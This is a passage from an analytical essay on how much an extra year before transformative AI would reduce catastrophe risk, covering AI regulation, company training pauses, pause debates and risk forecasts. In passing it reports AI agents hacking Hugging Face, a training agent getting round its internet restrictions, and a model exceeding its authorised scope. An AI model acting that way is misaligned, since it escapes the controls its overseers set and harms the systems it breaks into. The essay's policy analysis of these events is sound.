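Europe is also still appointing regulators and hiring staff. Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor for the AI Act, but many countries are less advanced. In October 2026 the legal consultant Andres Ojaver said that member states were still setting up their market surveillance authorities, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026). Illinois gave oversight to its emergency management agency and will charge large developers for the cost, which should make it easier to pay for staff.

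The work of oversight is growing too. The American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or growth of 88% a year. If the work grows in proportion to the number of models, an office has to nearly double its staff every year to give each model the same attention. The staff needed probably grows more slowly than that, because one company's models resemble one another and share a framework.

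Regulators and auditors also need access. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The law does not expressly let the auditor run tests on the model. The audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. The company decides in that framework which capabilities count as dangerous, so a company with weak thresholds could receive a clean report.

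Tests would still be unreliable even with full access, as Astra's testers found. TechNet's objection to the Illinois audits is partly right for the same reason. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms already have the skills. These firms may well be able to check whether a company followed its procedures, but that check wouldn't show whether the procedures work.

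Enforcement so far has relied mostly on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, four months after the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives his grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which is specific to AI. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

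California's AI law had been in force for six months when the attack happened but didn't cover it, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Illinois law, inspired by California's, shows how such a gap can arise. It defines a "critical safety incident" as a death or injury, a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An attack that only broke into a company's computers meets this definition only if the deception clause applies.

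So a prosecutor with staff, using a century-old kind of claim, did more in four months than the specialised law did. An extra year gives offices like his more time to learn the subject. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the day after Bonta's suit became news, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The year also makes a court ruling before TAI arrives more likely, though large cases often last longer than a year.

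The fall in catastrophe risk can be estimated as E × r × k, where E is the fall, in percentage points, if good rules were fully in place and fully enforced, r is the share of those rules in force, and k is the share of the needed capacity that exists. As an illustration, if E is 2 points, and r is 60% and k is 30% at the end of 2027, the risk falls by 0.36 points.

| What happens during 2028 | Rules in force | Capacity | Fall in risk | Value of the year |
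|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules, no new capacity | 70% | 30% | 0.42 points | +0.06 |
| New capacity, no new rules | 60% | 50% | 0.60 points | +0.24 |
| Both | 70% | 50% | 0.70 points | +0.34 |
| New capacity, but Congress overrides most state laws | 20% | 50% | 0.20 points | −0.16 |

All these inputs are guesses, but whenever capacity is scarcer than rules, hiring and training add more than another statute does. A year can also have negative value if a single federal law undoes several state ones. Raising capacity is expensive, though. If the number of models grows 88% during the year, oversight bodies need about three times as many staff to go from 30% to 50% of the capacity the work requires.

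### Whether any of this lowers the risk

There is no direct evidence for the value of E. Aviation regulators can compare accident rates before and after a rule because they have many accidents to count, but the catastrophe that AI rules are meant to prevent has not happened. The available evidence is about steps between a rule and its effect on catastrophe, such as whether companies behave differently.

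Companies do change their documents in response to state laws. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of all three states. Mondaq takes this as a sign that the industry is moving towards the states' standard. But a framework is only a promise about conduct, and Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had published a safety framework more than two years earlier and both national institutes already existed. One incident can't show how many others these measures prevented, but it does make a high estimate of E harder to defend.

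People who think the laws matter a lot point to enforceability. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy at Anthropic, said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. Until 2026 a company could break its own safety framework without being fined, but now California can fine it. New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised from its share sale. Fines that small work mainly by embarrassing the company, unless the EU also acts. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

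Others think the present milestones matter little, because they mostly require companies to write things down. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law does not let officials stop a release they think is dangerous. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the federal government to have that power. If only a power like this would make a large difference, an extra year is valuable mainly because lawmakers might enact it in that time, and the duties already scheduled add little. AI Central's criticism that recent bills ignore weak sandboxes also supports the view that the present milestones matter little.

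The argument that the rules do harm comes mainly from industry. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and concerns money, so it is relevant to catastrophe risk only if the rules take up time that careful companies would have spent on safety or slow careful companies more than careless ones.

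Some rules may also reduce safety. A clean audit could reassure a government about a company whose thresholds are too weak, and a law can lock in requirements based on today's understanding. Fiefia, who supports state regulation, objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If Congress passed such a provision during the extra year, states would find it harder to respond to later developments.

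For these reasons, it seems best to give E a wide range, from zero to a few points, and to allow some chance that the year makes the rules worse. Incident reports may provide better evidence. If companies must report incidents within 72 hours, regulators can count the incidents at each company and see whether they become rarer after an audit or a fine. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish its first summary of such reports by 1 January 2029, a day after the extra year in this example ends.

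## Adjusting for how the year is gained

Most of what an extra year brings depends on the route of delay, though rules that legislators have already scheduled will take effect regardless. A normal year, in which the safety field grows 21% and works with the newest models, is worth 2.8 points in the running example. A year of delay can be worth less if it also slows safety researchers or if the postponed progress happens quickly once the delay ends. A route's multiplier is the fraction of a normal year's value that it provides, so a route with a multiplier of 0.5 is worth 1.4 points a year.

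If progress slows because new methods are hard to find, rather than because developers choose to wait, safety researchers keep access to the newest models. Every developer faces the same obstacle, so the delay gives careless developers no advantage over careful ones. But the supply of chips keeps growing during the delay, so the missing method will run on more of them when someone finds it.

A shortage of chips or power also slows everyone, but safety work needs chips too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026, heavy use of Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Weeks earlier, the company had begun monitoring its models more closely, with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute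 cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that is turning customers away will find it harder to spare that compute.

When a single company pauses, its safety staff can keep studying its best model while the rest of the industry continues. How much the pause delays TAI depends on the company's lead.

Leading companies could also pause together. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause as well, until they had adequate precautions.

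An international limit on training would bind every country that signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a stricter measure, a prohibition on superintelligence.

| Route | Can researchers use frontier models? | Does safety hiring go on? | Do chips and methods pile up? | Does a less careful rival catch up? | Is the time kept when the delay ends? |
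|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress | Yes | Yes, slightly slower | Chips do | No | Mostly kept |
| Scarce chips or power | Yes, with less computing for experiments | Yes, slightly slower | Methods do, a little | Only if the shortage spares that rival | Kept |
| One company's pause | Its own staff can | Yes, and the company can reassign engineers | Yes, inside the company | Yes, within months | Lost once a rival passes |
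| Pause by leading companies | Yes, the existing ones | More slowly, but companies can reassign engineers | Both do | Developers outside the pact do, within about a year | Partly lost |
| International limit | Yes, unless the limit covers use | More slowly | Chips do, unless the limit covers them | Only by cheating | Depends on how governments lift it |

### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It rolled back the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The worry is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead.

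OpenAI still had a commitment of this kind. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, obliged it to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. Several other pauses followed:

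| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What the company did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on models it meant to release | Two weeks | Secured and attacked its own research environments, expanded monitoring |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | Ran smaller training jobs and tests to gather evidence of alignment |
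| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Strengthened sandboxes and monitoring |
| From late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Unclear | Safety and security work |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |
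| November | Early training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January | Moved engineers to safety, fixed security flaws |
| November | Anthropic's general releases of new frontier models | Until it is better at spotting misuse | Improved its detection of misuse |

OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security failures. In one of them, an agent in a training task got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Webtekno could not establish whether the pause was still in force around the start of December. Anthropic, by contrast, says that no incident prompted its November delay.

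Most of the time went on security, most clearly with the delayed model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. This work protects against theft and escape but adds little to alignment research. OpenAI's August work was closer to alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its smaller runs were meant to assess model behaviour and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

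None of these pauses stopped all research. Anthropic kept running small experiments, and Amodei conceded that they would offset some but not all of the delay. When the large run starts in January, it will presumably incorporate whatever those experiments found.

Rivals also kept going. OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training environments. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic. OpenAI later said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Free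 Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*).

Withholding a release, unlike stopping training, leaves the developer with a new model to study. OpenAI's researchers can still learn from GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it probably moved the date of TAI very little. The same goes for releases that the American government held up. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A withheld release gives defenders time to prepare against misuse, but it also keeps the newest model from outside safety researchers. Estimates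 of catastrophe risk should count it as a delay of almost zero.

### "An extra year or two"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days, more than 1,200 people had signed. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* endorsed the request and described it as preparation for future coordination.

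The signers worked at companies that could have slowed down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they went to Washington instead. Each company may prefer that all slow down rather than all race, but a company that slows alone falls behind, so they all race. Only a verifiable, enforceable agreement avoids this.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rivals.

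Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He didn't propose to halt training. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. He believes slowing down could "greatly reduce" the risk if it gave companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and they used the time on alignment.

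He gave no figure for "greatly". If it means halving the risk in two years, each year would have to remove 29% of the remaining risk under the fixed-share formula, about three times the 10% in the earlier example. That is possible if current models are as informative as he says, but it is well above the rate implied by the field's growth alone.

Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version, exempting safety research.

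Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much delay this would add. He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" of the first essay. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can prepare its next training run while it waits, and some of the waiting would overlap with tests it would have done anyway.

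The waiting period does have one advantage over other pauses, because the newest model can speed up safety research during it but not capabilities research. Otherwise, an automated researcher would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) and thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Others want governments to go further than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

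Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone. If he would, China isn't his main reason for opposing one. Critics on the other side distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers that rules aimed at the few companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules for everyone else.

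Results up to early December 2026 were modest. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to exclude China, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, and Anthropic's evaluators have started work, though Zvi reports that the companies are not giving them full employee-like access, to protect trade secrets. The voluntary White House accord of September recommends similar evaluators, and the United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents.

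On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason before it answers. The proposal has no means of enforcement, so the only observable slowing is the few weeks that come from the companies' own actions.

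### Whether pauses backfire

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made two arguments against a pause, and she thinks either is enough. The first is that a partial pause will do harm if governments can't agree on a worldwide one. The second is that the power needed to enforce a worldwide pause is more dangerous than the AI.

She argues from the history of alignment that a partial pause would do harm. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she says, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they produced philosophical arguments and small demonstrations, most of which proved useless. In her account, real progress came once they had large language models to work on and used RLHF to turn them into helpful assistants. She expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which plausible but false theories become entrenched because no experiment can refute them. She also expected the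 work to move to countries outside the pause. When the pause ended, she thought, a burst of stored-up progress would shorten the dangerous period.

She put the chance of permanent tyranny at 30% to 40% if efforts to enforce a worldwide pause succeeded, and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%. On those figures, even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would remove at most two percentage points of risk and add at least 30.

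A critic who had written for the same debate argued that Belrose was attacking a straw man, because nobody wants a temporary pause followed by no limits at all. He wanted governments to monitor computing power immediately and negotiate permanent rules, with restrictions in the meantime only as a stopgap. He agreed that removing all limits after a pause would make a sudden takeoff more likely. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't bring about the treaty that is supposed to follow, and that her critics needed to explain what happens if it never comes.

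They also disagreed about precedent. One sceptic claimed that no country had given up a powerful and profitable technology in 150 years. The critic countered with the ban on CFCs, which had many uses but damaged the ozone layer, and the United Nations declaration against human cloning. He also described the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as mostly effective. But CFCs had substitutes, and the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, so neither case is very close to a limit on the most advanced AI.

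A different objection to Belrose's tyranny figure is that "enforcing a pause" could mean anything from a world body with military powers to an ordinary treaty with inspections. Her estimate mostly concerns a world body, because she thinks global governance would be necessary. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% and the chance of tyranny under an inspected treaty at 2% would reach the opposite conclusion from hers with the same arithmetic. A one-year limit also needs much less enforcement than a permanent one. Since the tyranny would result from the pause and not from TAI, it counts among the harms of delay and doesn't lower the multiplier.

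Another commenter disputed the history, arguing that the failure of early theorists doesn't show that present methods work, because training a model to behave well may only teach it to play a pleasant character. The winter Belrose predicted looks less likely now than in 2023. In a pause starting in 2026, researchers would have Astra and Claude to experiment on, and they are unlikely to run out of things to learn from these models in a year. The autumn's releases suggest that her prediction about rivals has held up better.

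Bostrom also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", and he would rather pause after AGI exists than before. His model counts only the interests of people now alive. In it, if launching without delay carries a 20% risk and each year of waiting removes a tenth of that risk, the best delay is about eight months. If a poorly implemented pause cuts the yearly reduction to 1%, it is best not to delay at all, because people keep dying of other causes while safety barely improves.

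### A multiplier for each route

The multiplier can be written as

m = d × (q − c × v) − h.

Here d is the share of the year for which the route holds back the frontier, and q is the safety work done in that time relative to a normal year. The clawback c and the late-to-early ratio v mean the same as in the break-even condition. I use 1.5 for v, a compromise between Soares's 1 and Christiano's 2. The harm from leaving a less careful developer in front is h. All the inputs below are judgements.

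| Route | d | q | c | h | Multiplier | Plausible range | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress | 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1 | 2.0 points |
| Scarce chips or power | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.9 | 2.1 points |
| One company's pause | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 points |
| Pause by leading companies | 0.75 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.85 | 1.0 point |
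| International limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.8 | 1.5 points |

The values of d come from the gaps between developers. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead that pauses for a year therefore delays the frontier by a quarter of a year. If all the leading American companies pause, Chinese developers reach the frontier after about nine months. Under an international limit, cheating shortens the delay a little.

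The values of q start from the effect of capability on hiring. If the climb to TAI takes twice as long, it keeps between 54% and 82% of a calendar year's gain when safety effort depends entirely on capability, and all of it when effort depends only on the calendar, so about 0.85 is a reasonable middle value for q. A chip shortage lowers q by another tenth because experiments shrink. By the same reasoning, a year frozen at today's capability would get about 0.8, but deliberate pauses free up engineers. If three companies each moved 150 engineers to safety for the year, as Anthropic was roughly doing, and a third of that work counted as alignment research, the extra 150 researcher-years would raise the frozen year's gain from 2.1 to 2.6 points and q to about 1. Under an international limit, q is lower because companies that didn't choose to stop would probably move more of their engineers to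 products. If only one company pauses, the rest of the field keeps growing as usual.

Clawback depends on what has piled up during the pause and on how much progress toward TAI is still missing when it ends. If developers then move at double speed and need seven months of ordinary progress to reach TAI, they get there in three and a half months, and about 0.3 of the year is lost. The clawback figure, c, is lower for an international limit, on the assumption that governments also restrict chips or lift the limit in steps. If they lifted it all at once and c rose to 0.5, the multiplier would fall from 0.55 to about 0.15. The multiplier for an international limit is more sensitive to c, and so to how the limit ends, than to any other number in its row.

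On these guesses, delays that nobody chose are worth more than deliberate ones, mostly because they affect everyone at once. A deliberate pause is worth more if companies move more of their staff to alignment. If all the work of those 450 engineers counted, the multiplier for leading companies would rise from 0.35 to about 0.6.

The figure for one company covers a full year, but the value of pausing drops sharply partway through. While the company is still ahead, each week of its pause is worth a little over half a normal week. After a rival passes it, further weeks are worth nothing, and they may do harm if that rival is careless. Anthropic's six weeks would be worth about 0.2 points if it was going to reach TAI first with no one close behind, and almost nothing if another company is ahead. Supporters of SURA would also count the benefit of the alarm a company could raise by stopping for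 good, which the formula omits.

All five multipliers apply to a delay that starts now. If a pause begins just before TAI, the year gained is a late year and counts 1.5 times as much. The multiplier for an international limit then rises from 0.55 to about 0.95, and for a pause by leading companies from 0.35 to about 0.75. However, companies can pause late only if each of them still has a lead to give up.

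## Checking against published estimates

In the running example, a deliberate delay that starts now is worth between 0.1 and 1.5 points a year, depending on the route. Several people have guessed the effect of delay directly, without a formula for research, and their guesses range from almost nothing to about 7 points a year. Most were answering slightly different questions, so their guesses need some conversion before they can be compared.

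### Whether five years could halve the risk

The widest disagreement is in a 2025 online exchange between two people who appear to be Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and Matthew Barnett, a sceptic about pauses. Greenblatt thought a well-timed slowdown of five years or less was achievable and "could easily cut risk by a huge amount", because it would massively increase the total work on safety. A factor of two felt about right to him, and he was sympathetic to higher figures.

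Halving the risk in five years means removing 13% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 6.5 percentage points and the fifth by 3.7. If it starts at 20%, those reductions are 2.6 and 1.5 points. Halving the risk in three years would mean removing 21% of the remaining risk each year.

If the risk starts at 50% and each point of research success removes a point of risk, the logarithmic formula implies that halving the risk takes about 2,900 researcher-years of work in each of the five years. That is almost five times the present technical staff. Greenblatt expected a huge increase in work, and AI could supply part of it, but a pause that left the field at its present size would fall well short of what is needed to halve the risk.

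Barnett doubted that delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, even if it were long and well timed. He acknowledged that he had said little to justify this, but there are two possible reasons for it. The starting risk may be low. On Belrose's estimate of 1% to 2%, even a pause that halved the risk would remove at most one percentage point in five years. Clawback may also reduce the benefit, because a burst of progress after the pause would cancel some of the time gained. Neither reason supports Barnett's view for someone who puts the starting risk at 50% and expects governments to lift the pause gradually.

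The exchange also contains figures, such as 0.1% a year, for the extra risk a participant would accept to avoid a year's delay. These figures reflect the participant's values, but they are easy to mistake for estimates of how much risk an extra year would remove.

A separate discussion about handing safety research over to AI gives more detail on why more work might help so much. One participant guessed that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of ordinary machine-learning research at the right time. He didn't think this needed a deep theory of alignment. Such research could make AI systems much less likely to deliberately mislead their testers, and it would be much easier with powerful AI to experiment on.

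His critic said the claim that ordinary research makes up most of the necessary work was a wild guess. He also argued that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the proposed methods would tend to work or fail together. If there is a one-in-five chance that all the methods fail and leave the risk at 50%, the overall risk can't fall below 10%, however well the methods do otherwise. Mistakes in controlling the AI during the experiments would add to that risk. The first participant had himself said the total reduction was unclear, though it seemed substantial to him.

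He gave no length of time, so his estimate has no yearly rate. A tenfold reduction is 21% a year over ten years or 37% a year over five. His view implies that the timing of a delay matters a great deal, because most of the work has to wait for powerful AI.

### Greenblatt's scenarios

In October 2025 Greenblatt described a set of scenarios, labelled as plans, for how seriously the world might take the risk of misaligned AI. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover in the most favourable scenario, which allows about ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk with almost no effort.

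Dividing the 68-point difference by ten years gives 6.8 points a year. Under the fixed-share formula, each year removes 21% of the remaining risk, so the first year is worth almost 16 points and the tenth about 2. These figures are the largest anyone could draw from a published estimate of this kind, and they overstate the value of time alone.

The scenarios differ in more than time. In a world where safety work gets ten years, governments also want to slow down and companies use the time well. In the worst scenario, people make almost no effort on safety, so delaying transformative AI by ten years would probably achieve little.

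Estimating the value of time requires a guess about how much will and competence would achieve without it. Suppose they alone would cut the risk from 75% to 30%. The ten years then cut it from 30% to 7%, an average of 2.3 percentage points a year, or 14% of the remaining risk each year. That is close to the 13% implied by the five-year pause. If will and competence alone would cut the risk to 15%, the ten years reduce it by only 0.8 points a year, or 7% of the remaining risk each year.

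But political will and time can't be separated completely, because a deliberate delay requires political will. Some of the gain from better governance belongs in the estimate for a treaty, because the governments that signed it would probably also pay for safety work. That gain doesn't belong in the estimate for a chip shortage, which wouldn't make anyone more careful.

### Forecasts by arrival date

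Other forecasters have estimated the risk for several possible arrival dates, usually of AGI, a term they use much as this estimate uses TAI. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), put the overall risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 50% and invited others to add their forecasts.

He divided the worlds that succeed into three groups. In 10% of all worlds, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and timelines hardly matter. In another 20%, people solve it mostly through hard technical work. More time probably helps the field grow in these worlds, though it could also mean less time with strong systems. In the last 20%, governments and companies help by slowing down. He wasn't sure whether longer timelines would make that more likely, because the leading developers might not care about alignment by then. He thought the effect was slightly positive,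 since a longer wait probably brings more warning shots.

The question soon appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus as well. By November 2025, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) listed figures that are probably the combined forecasts of Metaculus users, although it is unclear how many took part. The table compares them with the votes in Lifland's thread, where each period from 2025 onwards received 41 to 43 votes. Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice, which makes no real difference to the medians.

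| AGI arrives | Lifland | Median vote in his thread | Greenblatt's vote | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 75% | 53% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 65% | 41% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 46% | 30% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 34% | 28% | 15% |

All four columns fall, but at different rates. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the Metaculus figure falls by 2.9 points a year from the late 2020s to the mid-2030s, then by 0.8 points a year until about 2050, after which it barely changes. The median vote falls by about 1.3 points a year in both intervals up to 2050, which fits a straight line. The Metaculus figure is better described by a constant percentage decline each year, which makes an extra year worth most when TAI would otherwise come soon.

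Individual voters disagreed even more about the slope. Kokotajlo and Habryka both put the risk at about 90% for AGI in the late 2020s. For 2040–2059, Kokotajlo's figure was 50% and Habryka's was 87%, so the implied value of a year differs about eightfold between them. Two other voters thought AGI would be riskier after 2060 than before 2030.

Greenblatt's figures also differ greatly depending on how the question is put. His votes fall by 12 points between the late 2020s and the 2030s, or about 3.4% of the remaining risk a year, while his scenarios imply 21%. He may have changed his mind between 2022 and 2025, but the questions also concern different kinds of years. A later arrival date mostly adds ordinary years, while the scenario adds years in which people work hard on safety. The value of a deliberate and well-run year probably lies between the two estimates.

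In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which AGI was as likely as not. The 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers made public gave a median risk of 25% and a median year of 2033. Respondents who gave earlier years tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25.

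If the dates roughly followed a bell curve, that correlation corresponds to about 1.6 points less risk for each year later. With 59 people, though, a correlation of this size is barely distinguishable from zero. It also compares different people. Someone who thinks machine intelligence is easy to build may expect it both to arrive early and to get out of control, and postponing AGI wouldn't change either belief.

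The table converts all these estimates to yearly rates. For the forecasts by date, the rates run from the late 2020s to about 2050.

| Estimate | People | Change in risk | Points a year | Share of remaining risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, pause of five years | 1 | Halved | 5 from a 50% start, 2 from 20% | 13% |
| Greenblatt, ten-year scenario against almost no effort | 1 | 75% to 7% | 6.8 | 21% |
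| Barnett, any delay | 1 | Tiny | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The 2022 paper on AI timelines | 1 | 50% to 0 in fifty years | 1 | 2% at first |
| Lifland | 1 | 60% to 50% | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Median vote in his thread | 41–43 | 75% to 46% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Metaculus | Unclear | 50% to 16% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Summit survey, across people | 59 | Not applicable | About 1.6 | About 5% |

The lower half of the table is weaker evidence for a value of about one point a year than it appears, because none of its rows comes from asking anyone about a delay.

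### Worlds where AI comes late

Forecasts of risk could fall steeply with later arrival dates even if delaying TAI did not reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 60% in worlds where takeoff is fast and 20% in worlds where it is slow. Suppose also that the chance of being in a fast world is 75% if TAI arrives in 2030 and 25% if it arrives in 2045. The risk is then 50% for 2030 and 30% for 2045, a slope of 1.3 points a year, the same as the median vote in Lifland's thread. Yet in this example, delaying TAI by fifteen years would not change the risk, because a delay doesn't turn a fast world into a slow one.

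This problem is called confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the date and the risk, so the two move together without one causing the other. The slower takeoff in Forethought's late worlds is a likely example, since it may only reflect that AI is hard to improve in those worlds. A slower takeoff lowers the risk partly because many protections use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities rise quickly. A treaty would bring this benefit only if it also limited how fast capabilities rose.

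Other reasons for the fall would apply to a delay. A later date gives the safety field more years to grow, researchers in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity more time to find something useful for alignment or AI governance, and governments more time to notice the problem and spend money on it. The slope of the forecasts therefore reflects both a real effect of time and an unknown amount of confounding.

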